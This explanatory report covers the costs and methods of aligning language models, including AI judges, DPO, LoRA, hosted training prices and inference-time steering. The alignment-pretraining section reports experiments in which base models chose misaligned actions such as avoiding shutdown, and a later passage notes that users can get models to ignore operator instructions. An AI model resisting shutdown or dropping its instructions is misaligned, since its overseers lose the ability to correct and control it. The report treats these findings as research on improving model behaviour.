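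A weaker judge also worked. When PaLM 2 XS labelled the training data for a model of its own size, evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. The figure rose to 74% when Lee and colleagues dropped the reward model and had the judge score every new answer from 1 to 10 during training. This removes the need for a labelling stage, but the developer must run the judge throughout reinforcement learning. Developers have since extended the idea to rubrics, where a model checks an answer against a list of criteria for a particular task. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to use reinforcement learning where no program can verify the result.

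The UltraFeedback dataset brought similar training to developers outside the large companies. Cui and colleagues used it to train a reward model and then a 13-billion-parameter chat model. The chat model's average win rate on three tests, with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 53% to 70%. Its average on nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning rose only from 63.3 to 64.3, so the training mainly changed how the model answered. Cui and colleagues had not deliberately included any safety conversations, and they warned that hostile prompts might still draw toxic or unethical replies. A developer that used only this dataset got cheap training in helpfulness and honesty but very little training in refusing harmful requests.

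### Doing without a strong judge

Using GPT-4 as a judge was expensive for a small team. The Allen Institute for AI spent about $10,000 on GPT-4o's scores for the 271,000 prompts in Tülu 3's preference data. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the institute could have skipped this step with almost no loss in benchmark performance.

The researchers used the same prompts and the same 8-billion-parameter starting model. For every prompt, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the "preferred" answer and the even smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the "rejected" one. No judge looked at either answer. The researchers assumed that the larger model had done better, and when they checked, GPT-4o agreed in 80.5% of cases. Preference training on these pairs raised the 8B model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 after training on the original data. Writing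 the answers took about 6% as much computation as before.

The 3B model scored only 57.5 itself, but Geng and colleagues argue that the student learns from the difference between two answers, so neither has to be better than what the student can already write. They showed this with a trivial feature, the number of sections with bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three sections lowered the number to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three sections over answers with two raised the number to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

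They also proved a version of the claim for a simple classifier. Each model can be represented as an arrow of length 1, and so can the correct rule. The smaller the angle between a model's arrow and the correct one, the more accurate the model, so the cosine of that angle measures its quality. If the cosine is 0.7 for the student, 0.5 for the better teacher and 0.3 for the worse one, training pushes the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse. Along the correct direction, that push is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is positive even though both teachers are weaker than the student.

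The push also includes the difference between the two teachers' errors, and the student improves only if this difference does not reinforce its own errors too strongly. In a model with many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely point in the same direction. An error that both teachers share equally cancels out. But if the better teacher also writes longer answers or uses more headings, the student learns that habit too.

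The method has limits. Pairing answers from a 72-billion-parameter model with those from models of 32 or 14 billion made the student worse than before, perhaps because training taught it to avoid answers that were already better than its own. The starting model had also learned from human-written and GPT-4o answers in an earlier stage, so the recipe still relied on strong supervision. The 11 benchmarks mostly test knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following, so matching Tülu 3 on them does not establish that the cheaper model refuses the right requests.

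In *ICON²*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) went further and had the model being trained write its own prompts and both the preferred and rejected answers. A chat model given only the marker that opens a user's turn will continue with a plausible request, and the team repeated this to get a million prompts. To get the answers, they first ran the model under contrasting instructions, such as to be honest or dishonest, and recorded how its internal activity differed. This gave them a direction for honesty, and they found others for harmlessness, helpfulness and general quality. They kept the 100,000 prompts that matched one of these directions most closely. They then added a small multiple of the direction to the activity in the model's middle layers while it wrote the preferred answer, and subtracted a small multiple while it wrote the rejected one.

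Each pair needs only two answers and no separate judge. The team estimated the computing cost at $149, compared with $210 to $287 for three methods that generate several answers and select among them. The estimate doesn't include writing the million prompts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model compares answers with those of a reference model, the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3 8B rose from 5.6% to 23.2%. Training on UltraFeedback instead raised it to 12.7%.

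This procedure reduces the written standard to a pair of short instructions, and the model's existing associations with them also determine what counts as harmless. Chen and colleagues warn that the method could pass on the base model's biases or favour harmful but superficially plausible answers, and they recommend adding human checks.

### What 100,000 comparisons cost

The often-quoted price of $0.67 for a human label is an estimate by Lee and colleagues, not a price they paid. They applied Google Cloud's 2023 list price for human classification work, about $0.11 per 50 words, to a document and two summaries totalling 304 words (304 ÷ 50 × $0.11 = $0.67). The estimate excludes the cost of training annotators and any premium for experts, but *The Economics of Alignment* (Sarr, 2025) presents it as a price for complex evaluations and expert domains.

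For the judging model, Lee and colleagues counted 830 tokens (words or pieces of words) read and 61 written per judgement, with two judgements per pair to cancel the effect of order. At GPT-4's 2023 prices of $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written, a comparison cost

2 × (830 × $0.00003 + 61 × $0.00006) = $0.057.

For 100,000 comparisons, the judge reads 166 million tokens and writes 12.2 million. Token prices have fallen a lot since 2023 and differ widely between models, so the table uses round prices for a current judge of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Many current models reason at length before they answer, so one row includes 2,000 written tokens per judgement for this reasoning. The expert rows use the $128 an hour estimated earlier for Mercor's specialists.

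| Who compares the answers | Cost per comparison | Cost of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist, one hour each | $128 | $12.8 million |
| Specialist, five minutes each | $10.67 | $1.07 million |
| Human labeller at the 2023 list price | $0.67 | $67,000 |
| GPT-4 at 2023 prices | $0.057 | $5,700 |
| Current judge with long reasoning | $0.022 | about $2,200 |
| Current judge with a short explanation | $0.002 | about $230 |

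In 2023, the human labeller cost about 12 times as much as the model. At the assumed current prices, a human labeller costs 30 to 300 times as much, and a specialist costs hundreds or thousands of times as much. The comparison with specialists is fair only if the model can do the specialist's job.

These figures cover only the judging. Writing the answers costs extra, but not much with a small model, as Chen and colleagues' $149 for about 100,000 pairs shows. At these prices, judging is no longer a serious obstacle for anyone who can afford to train a model. Deciding what the judge should look for, and checking that it does, still takes skilled people.

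### Where substitution fails

Model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, so random choices would match a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time. In Lee and colleagues' summarising task, PaLM 2 L matched the human choice in 78% of cases where the annotators were confident. Earlier researchers found that human annotators agreed with each other on 73% to 77% of that dataset.

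Such averages can make a judge look safer than it is. Many of the mistakes different people make cancel out over thousands of labels, but a single model's mistakes don't, because it makes the same ones every time. Suppose it chooses the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model that fits the Bradley–Terry formula will then give the longer answer a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. More labels from the same judge will make the bonus more precise without removing it, and reinforcement learning will exploit it. The runaway headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment show how much a small, consistent preference can change a model.

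Random errors matter less than systematic ones. PaLM 2 XS matched human choices only 63% of the time, yet training on its labels still produced good summaries. It often chose by position. When the researchers swapped the answers, it preferred the same position in 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for PaLM 2 L. Developers know about this bias and can cancel it by swapping the answers. Biases towards length and style are harder to correct, because a longer answer is sometimes better and people also tend to favour longer answers.

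A shared bias can also go unnoticed in the evaluation. On a subset of 266 pairs, GPT-4 gave Cui and colleagues' chat model an average win rate of 67%, close to the 64% given by people. But on one of the three tests GPT-4 gave it 61% and people gave it 46%, while on another GPT-4 gave it 57% and people gave it 68%. Claude 3, which comes from a different company, gave it an average of 76%. A developer that uses the same judge, or closely related ones, for training and evaluation could easily miss what people dislike about its model.

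Model judges also struggle with problems they cannot solve themselves. For the reasoning questions in this set, Cui and colleagues had an expert work out the right answers. The human verdicts closely matched the expert's, but GPT-4 recorded too few ties and too many losses for the model being tested. Models have since become much better at mathematics and coding, so they can judge harder problems. The limitation remains when the judge knows no more than the model it is grading, and the judge will accept errors that both make. Lee and colleagues recommend that trained human experts remain the standard in medicine, law and employment.

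Questions about disputed values may have no correct answer. Under one of Anthropic's principles, the judging model picks the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. People disagree about what such a person would say on abortion or assisted dying, so the model's choice depends on its training. Human labelling has a similar problem. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that annotators' perspectives affect their labels, and that clients and project managers often decide which values count. But a developer can see when human annotators disagree, whereas a single judging model gives consistent answers that hide the disagreement. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in an ad hoc way for research and wanted a wider group of people to write future ones, which would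 add back some of the cost that the method saves.

### Dividing the work between people and models

A developer can reserve human labelling for the comparisons where it helps most. In *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), the Allen Institute for AI tried this with more than 10,000 pairs of answers that both crowdworkers and GPT-4 had labelled. The team trained reward models on different mixtures of the two kinds of label and measured each one on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. They then fitted a formula that predicts the score from the kinds of comparison that people label, and used it to search for the best mixture.

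The best mixture for this dataset, in which people labelled about 37% of the items, beat a set labelled entirely by people. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or made moderately complex demands. Miranda suggests that simple cases don't need a person and that very complex ones may be as hard for people as for models.

Splitting 100,000 comparisons this way between human labels at $0.67 each and model labels at $0.057 each would cost about $28,400, compared with $67,000 for human labels alone. But the team first had to collect both kinds of label for thousands of items to learn a rule for dividing them, so a developer with a small project would save money only if it could reuse someone else's rule.

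Simply adding model labels to human ones may not help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% with human labels alone, but the difference was not significant. The benefit in the Allen Institute's experiment came from choosing which judgements to assign to humans and which to models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes newer research that treats a model's labels as plentiful but biased measurements and uses a small number of good human labels to correct them.

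The Allen Institute's results suggest that safety labelling should be one of the last tasks a careful developer moves from paid annotators to a model. A developer who only wants a pleasant assistant has less reason to keep paying annotators, because the model's labels are good enough for that.

### Copying an aligned model

Distillation, the most direct way to make an assistant, needs no judge, human or model. A developer sends prompts to a stronger model, stores the replies and trains its own model to predict them. If the stronger model politely refuses a request, the developer's model learns to do the same. The developer doesn't have to decide which requests to refuse, or even read the policy behind the stronger model's behaviour. Training on synthetic preference data is a milder form of distillation. Lee and colleagues note that a reward model trained on another model's labels is a distilled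 version of that model.

How much a model gains from imitation depends first on the teacher model. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned their 8B model on answers from Qwen models of six sizes. It improved only when the teacher was stronger than the student, and the gains grew with the teacher's ability. In a separate test, imitating weaker models cut Llama 3.1 8B's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Preference training on the same data, which paired each answer with a still weaker one, raised the original score slightly, to 64.5. A developer that relies on imitation therefore needs continuing access to a better model.

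Imitation also transfers refusals incompletely. In Anthropic's experiment, the model trained only to copy the revised, harmless answers was less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than the models that went on to learn from comparisons of harmlessness, whether people or a model made them. One likely reason is that comparisons, unlike good examples, also show a model what to avoid. Anthropic's researchers had chosen their examples for safety, whereas a developer that collects replies mainly to improve coding or mathematics will probably gather few refusals. Its copy may be capable and polite but have little training on harmful requests.

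Some protections cannot carry over to the copy. A filter that runs outside the original model affects the copy's weights only through the replies it blocked. Test results for the original do not apply to the copy. The copy's developer also has no written standard of its own, so it has nothing definite to test the copy's behaviour against.

The legal and political dispute over distillation is mostly about capability. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026)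 reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation is a routine research method, but a company can still break a contract by using it. If the American companies manage to stop distillation of their models, developers would lose a cheap source of good replies, and perhaps of verdicts too, since a score from a closed model is also one of its outputs. They would not have to go back to human labellers, because Geng and colleagues' preference pairs came from small Qwen models that anyone can download, and Chen and colleagues' method needs no model other than the one being trained.

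## Cheaper ways to train on preferences

In the early years of RLHF, training on preference data was too demanding for most small teams. Simpler algorithms, smaller updates and rented training services have since made it one of the cheaper steps in aligning a model, at least for short runs.

### Why reinforcement learning was expensive to run

Much of the expense came from memory. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, allow 18 bytes for each parameter in training, which covers the parameter and the extra numbers needed to update it. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. PPO trains two of its four networks, the assistant and the network that estimates future reward, and keeps the reward model and the copy of the starting model frozen. If each network has 7 billion parameters, they take up

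7 billion × (18 + 18 + 2 + 2) bytes = 280 gigabytes (GB).

Supervised fine-tuning of the same model takes 126 GB of memory. An A100, a standard graphics processor for this work in 2023, has at most 80 GB, so PPO needed at least four of them even before it processed any text.

Training was also slow, because the model had to write new answers throughout. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) timed PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and found that producing and scoring the answers took 17.2 of the 18.75 seconds spent on each example. A model writes one token at a time, which uses the hardware inefficiently. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that less than 40% of the processors' capacity was used while the model was writing. A few long answers can also delay a whole batch, since the next stage cannot start until every answer is finished.

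The results were also unreliable. Santacroce and colleagues tried multiple times to stop their models from repeating their answers to questions from the Stack Exchange websites, but several still learned to do so. Srivastava and Aggarwal count a dozen or more settings in PPO that affect one another, compared with five to seven in supervised fine-tuning. A team has to pay for more computing each time it trains with new settings.

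Engineers have since made PPO cheaper. Yan and colleagues had the reward model start processing each answer while the assistant was still generating it, and moved unfinished long answers to the next batch. On eight H200 processors, a 7-billion-parameter model reached the same reward in 2,300 minutes instead of 4,300. At $8 per processor-hour, the current list price at the hosting company Fireworks AI, that would cut the cost from about $4,600 to $2,450. *PS-PPO* (2026), which describes another way to save memory and computation, notes that such savings could open this training to academic and poorly funded groups, but could also speed up development of models released without adequate safeguards.

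### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid reinforcement learning altogether. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from the same goal as RLHF, the highest reward after subtracting the drift penalty. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability of answer y under the frozen starting model and p(y) its probability under the model in training. RLHF tries to maximise the average of

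r(y) − β · log(p(y) / p₀(y)).

This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model, p*, takes the starting model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward answers:

p*(y) = p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer, so the solution is of no direct use. But it can be rearranged to give the reward:

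r(y) = β · log(p*(y) / p₀(y)) + β · log Z.

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. If judges preferred answer A to answer B, the developer can therefore train the assistant directly with the loss

−log σ( β · log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − β · log(p(B)/p₀(B)) ).

This is the penalty used to train a reward model, with the assistant's own probabilities in place of the scores.

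Suppose β is 0.1 and both answers are 200 tokens long. Before training, p equals p₀, so the formula gives A a 50% chance of being preferred and the loss is 0.69. If training makes each token of A 5% more likely and each token of B 5% less likely, the two logarithms end up about 20 apart. Multiplying by β gives 2, which raises the predicted preference for A to 88% and lowers the loss to 0.13. Small changes to each token are therefore enough to shift the preference substantially. Training also gives more weight to pairs the model still ranks wrongly. A pair ranked wrongly by 2 points gets a weight of 0.88, while one ranked correctly by the same margin gets 0.12. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could degenerate into producing poor text.

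DPO doesn't need a reward model or a network that estimates future reward, and the model doesn't generate answers during training. The table uses Srivastava and Aggarwal's allowances for a 7-billion-parameter model. It includes GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a simpler form of reinforcement learning.

| Method | Networks trained | Networks frozen | Memory | Answers written during training |
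|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | 126 GB | None |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 140 GB | None |
| GRPO with a reward model | 1 | 2 | 154 GB | Several per prompt |
| PPO | 2 | 2 | 280 GB | At least one per prompt |

In Rafailov and colleagues' tests, DPO did at least as well as PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and none of these tasks required long reasoning. Yan and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which PPO did better than DPO on reasoning.

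The likely reason is that DPO learns only from answers already in its dataset. As training changes the model, it may start making mistakes that appear in none of the pairs, and DPO cannot detect them. PPO scores the model's latest answers, so it can penalise a new mistake if the reward model gives it a low score. The DPO loss also depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two answers, so training can reduce the loss by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. A developer can recover some of the benefit of online training by having the current model write new answers, getting them judged and running DPO again, which is affordable now that a model can do the judging.

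GRPO keeps the online training but drops the network that estimates future reward. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts at a math problem are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above the average and the others 0.25 below, so training makes the correct ones more likely and the others less likely. Dropping the network saves memory, but GRPO has to generate more text.

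### Training a small part of the model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters that any of these methods has to train. Most of a language model's parameters are in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner matrices.

A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has 67,108,864 parameters. At a rank of 16, the first thin matrix is 8,192 × 16 and the second is 16 × 8,192. Their product has the same shape as the original, but the developer trains only

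16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 parameters,

or one for every 256 in the full matrix. At 18 bytes per trained parameter, full training of this matrix takes about 1.2 GB. With LoRA, the frozen matrix takes 134 megabytes and the correction about 5, so the total is almost nine times smaller. The saving in memory is much less than 256-fold because the frozen model still has to be loaded.

*LoRA* (2021) reports training 10,000 times fewer parameters on GPT-3 than full fine-tuning and using a third of the memory, with results as good or better on the four model families tested. The method works only if a fairly simple correction to the model is enough. That is plausible for tone, format and refusals, which mostly draw on abilities the model already has, but less certain for a long training run meant to teach new skills.

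With LoRA, the frozen copy also needs almost no extra memory, because switching off the correction restores the starting model. Santacroce and colleagues used this method and shared one base model between the assistant and the reward model, so PPO needed only one full model in memory. This allowed larger batches and cut the time per example from 18.75 seconds to 6.47. With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting models won 55.5% of comparisons on average, compared with 48.6% for supervised fine-tuning.

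### Tülu 3 and later open recipes

An algorithm is of limited use without data and settings that work. Earlier open recipes, including Tülu 2 and Zephyr-β, used simple pipelines, and their models had fallen behind on mathematics and following precise instructions. When *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) presented the Allen Institute for AI's recipe in November 2024, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard had released its post-training data. Tülu 3 appears to have been the first recipe published in full, with data, code, tests and the model from each stage, to produce models that could compete with AI companies' own assistants.

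The institute started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and fine-tuned them on about a million demonstrations. It then ran DPO on preference pairs, about 271,000 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Some pairs compared the fine-tuned model's answers with other models' answers. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on mathematics and precise instructions, with a program grading the answers. The team also removed training examples that overlapped with its tests and published its failed experiments.

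| Average score | Tülu 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 benchmarks | 76.2 | 74.1 | 75.3 |
| Safety | 88.3 | 76.5 | 91.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, judged by a model) | 49.8 | 33.4 | 47.3 |

Meta built its own assistant, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, on the same base model as Tülu 3. Tülu 3's lead over it came entirely from safety and chat. On the other ten benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following, Meta's version was ahead by an average of 0.3 points. Anyone could now download a recipe that, by these tests, made Meta's base model safer than Meta's own training had. The smaller Tülu 3 also beat Meta's 8B assistant, but it averaged 65.1, below Qwen 2.5 7B's 66.5.

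The institute's next major recipe, Olmo 3 (2025), used more demonstrations than the previous one but no more preference data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) reused the recipe for their own models and report in *Alignment Pretraining* that it uses 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 about safety, and 270,000 preference pairs, including 26,000 about safety. The institute made the pairs with Geng and colleagues' method, so this stage no longer needs a judge.

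Reinforcement learning has grown much more than the preference stage. The Olmo 3.1 run used about 150,000 processor-hours, which would cost about $1.2 million at the list price of $8 an hour, though large customers pay less. A small team can copy the demonstrations and DPO from these recipes, but probably not the longest reinforcement learning runs. Skipping those runs reduces the model's capability more than it worsens its behavior.

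Tice and colleagues also point out that the public safety data deals mainly with misuse, such as toxic content and requests for dangerous help, and barely covers deception or power-seeking by the model itself. A developer that follows the same recipe will have the same gap in its training data.

### What hosted training costs

A developer no longer needs its own hardware to train the largest open-weight models. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, opened its Tinker training service to everyone in December 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the time that the service could train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Customers send data and instructions over the internet, and the company runs the processors. LoRA suits this arrangement because many customers can share one copy of the frozen model.

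The prices below, in dollars per million tokens, come from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* and Fireworks AI's price page in November 2026.

| Model | Parameters | Service | Reading | Writing | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | Tinker | 0.195 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 552 billion | Both | 0.60 | 3.60 | 4.98 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | Tinker | 3.78 | 12.15 | 14.58 |
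| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | Fireworks | 4.86 | 12.15 | 14.58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Tinker | 6.00 | 25.00 | 32.00 |

Together AI, a competitor, also charges by the token. Its rates depend on the model's size, whether the customer uses supervised training or DPO, and whether the customer trains the whole model or only a LoRA correction. Most jobs cost at least $4. Fireworks rents dedicated processors by the hour for full training of the largest models.

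Consider a DPO run with 100,000 pairs, each with a 200-token prompt and two 400-token answers. The model being trained writes the answers, which comes to 80 million tokens, after reading each prompt twice, another 40 million. A current judge with short explanations costs about $230, as estimated earlier. DPO then processes each prompt with each answer, so one pass through the data is

100,000 × 2 × (200 + 400) = 120 million tokens.

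The frozen model must process the same 120 million tokens to supply p₀. Tinker charges the training price for this pass when the customer runs it through the training service, even though the pass doesn't update any weights.

| Step | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts and writing answers | $56 | $312 | $1,123 | $2,240 |
| Judging | $230 | $230 | $230 | $230 |
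| Pass through the frozen model | $53 | $598 | $1,750 | $3,840 |
| Training | $53 | $598 | $1,750 | $3,840 |
| Total | about $390 | about $1,740 | about $4,850 | about $10,150 |

Preference training of the strongest open-weight model thus costs about $10,000 in computing. Training on demonstrations costs more. Tice and colleagues went through the Olmo 3 conversations twice, for a total of about 4 billion tokens. Training on that many tokens would cost around $1,800 with Qwen3-8B and $58,000 with GLM-5.3. These figures exclude staff, tests and failed runs, which are part of the total budget.

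The price of reinforcement learning depends mostly on how long the answers are. If GLM-5.3 makes eight attempts at each of 10,000 problems and writes 2,000 tokens per attempt, one pass costs about $4,600, excluding grading and any drift penalty. With 20,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt, the same pass costs about $43,000. OpenAI instead charges $100 per hour of training time for its closed model o4-mini, according to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*.

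Hosted prices can also rise. Tinker raised its price for training Qwen3-8B from $0.40 to $0.44 in July 2026, according to *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026). Huynh, who writes for the cloud company Beam, estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting processors directly for small models. Customers pay the difference to avoid doing the engineering themselves.

How much skill they still need is less clear. Fireworks AI's *Fireworks Training* advertises ready-made recipes that a coding agent can set up and run, and suggests that hundreds to thousands of pairs are enough for DPO. At the lengths above, training GLM-5.3 on 1,000 pairs would cost about $35. But Fireworks has withdrawn its managed reinforcement learning service, so customers now have to run the training loop themselves, using its recipes as a starting point. They must also supply a way to score the answers, and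 a poor one will teach the model the wrong thing.

Nearly all the models on Tinker's list have already been post-trained. The only base models are two Qwen models with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters. Customers who choose GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro are adjusting an assistant whose maker has already decided how it should behave, and their own training can weaken or strengthen its refusals.

### Alignment pretraining

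Developers can also influence a model's behaviour before post-training. Base models learn from large amounts of writing about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on people and research papers about how models might deceive their developers. Tice and colleagues suspected that a model trained on this material would learn to predict that AI assistants behave badly, and so behave badly itself when told it was one.

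To test the idea, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. One model received the ordinary data, and another received the same data with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more received the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, while the other's showed them behaving badly. The documents were news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and stories.

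The team then gave each base model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. They had written documents about 2,671 of these scenarios. They wrote none about another 1,503, drawn from textbooks, to test whether the effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by documents | Misaligned choices, situations held back |
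|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it is easier because the developer does not have to search its whole dataset. The difference remained after all four models had gone through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

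Capability dropped slightly, with average scores on seven benchmarks falling by 2 to 4 percentage points after post-training. The model trained on the documents throughout lost the most, including 11 points each on an easy science test and a test of physical common sense. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task with real tools, and these models are far too weak for such tasks. The post-training also didn't include long reinforcement learning, which might gradually weaken the effect. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining data can shift a model's tendencies, but weaker evidence that the method would make a near-frontier model safe.

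For a developer already training a base model, the method adds little cost. Each of the team's runs took about 20,000 H100 hours, or $160,000 at Fireworks' list price. Generating the 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text used in one model would cost about $3,300 at Fireworks' price of $0.60 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b. A developer without its own base model would have to pay for the whole run to use the method from the start of training.

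Adding the synthetic documents late in training is much cheaper. Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic documents and half repeated from earlier training. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents from the beginning. Scaled down from the full run, this step would take about 36 processor-hours and cost less than $300.

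Outsiders who can get a base model can therefore use the method, but they have to turn the model into an assistant themselves. A company that downloads a finished assistant would be adding the documents after post-training, which the experiment did not test and which might damage the behaviour the company wanted to keep. The base model's developer can add the documents before post-training and mix them with its original data, so that everyone who builds on the model benefits.

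## Steering a model while it runs

A company that downloads a finished assistant can also change how it behaves without training it. Inference-time methods leave the model's weights unchanged and instead change the text that goes into the model, choose among its answers, influence each word as the model writes it, or block unsafe requests and replies. The operator can drop a method that fails, leaving the model intact, but must pay to run a successful method on every reply.

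### Instructions and rewritten prompts

The simplest method is for the operator to tell the model, in text placed before each user's message, what tone to take and what to decline. With a base model, operators can instead supply a few well-written exchanges for it to imitate, as in the published prompt URIAL. At DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's hosted price of $0.60 per million tokens read, 1,000 tokens of instructions add only $0.0006 to each reply, or $600 per million replies.

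Fixed instructions cannot repair a vague question, so Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *P-Aligner*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to rewrite each user's prompt before the main model reads it. To make the training data, they had GPT-4 rewrite 10,000 prompts repeatedly, following one principle at a time. One principle asks for more background detail, and another adds an instruction to refuse politely if the request involves offensive content. Llama 3.1 8B answered each version three times, a reward model scored the answers against the original prompt, and the average became the version's score. They directed more of the rewriting at promising versions. They then used DPO to train the small model to prefer the best version of each prompt to the worst.

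On four tests of instruction following, GPT-4-turbo beat GPT-4o in 5% to 10% of comparisons when it answered the original prompts and in 50% to 69% when it answered rewritten ones. Some of this gain may come from longer answers, since the rewritten prompts often ask for more detail and judges tend to reward length. The gain was smaller on ArenaHard, a test whose prompts are already specific. Each rewrite took about 0.1 seconds, compared with 5.3 seconds for the full search with GPT-4. Rewriting a prompt a second time brought no consistent benefit.

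A rewriter can misinterpret a request and send the main model the wrong question. These tests also used mostly ordinary requests, so they are poor evidence that rewriting helps against a hostile user. Instructions are weak protection because the model receives them as text alongside the user's text, and a persistent user can often get the model to ignore them.

### Choosing the best of several answers

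In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. The operator pays for n answers and n scores. Generating the answers in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the cost.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) limits how often the best of n answers, as scored by a reward model, can beat one fresh answer from the same model. All n + 1 answers come from the same source, so, ties aside, the fresh one has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring highest. Best-of-n can therefore win at most n/(n + 1) of these comparisons.

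There is also a limit on how far the method moves the model's behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of

log(probability of the answer with the method / probability under the original model)

over the answers users now receive. RLHF's drift penalty is β times the same logarithm. To calculate it for best-of-n, let u be the share of the model's possible answers, weighted by probability, that score no higher than a given answer. For an ordinary answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that all n answers fall below a given u is uⁿ, so the winner's u has density n·u^(n−1), and the winner is n·u^(n−1) times as likely as it was before. For winners, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is

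log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

| Answers written (n) | Highest possible win rate | Upper bound on departure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 nats |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 nats |
| 8 | 89% | 1.20 nats |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 nats |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 nats |

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is accurate when every possible answer is very unlikely, as with long texts, and n is not too large, but it can be far too high when there are few possible answers. For example, if a model outputs yes or no with equal probability and the reward model scores yes higher, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes.

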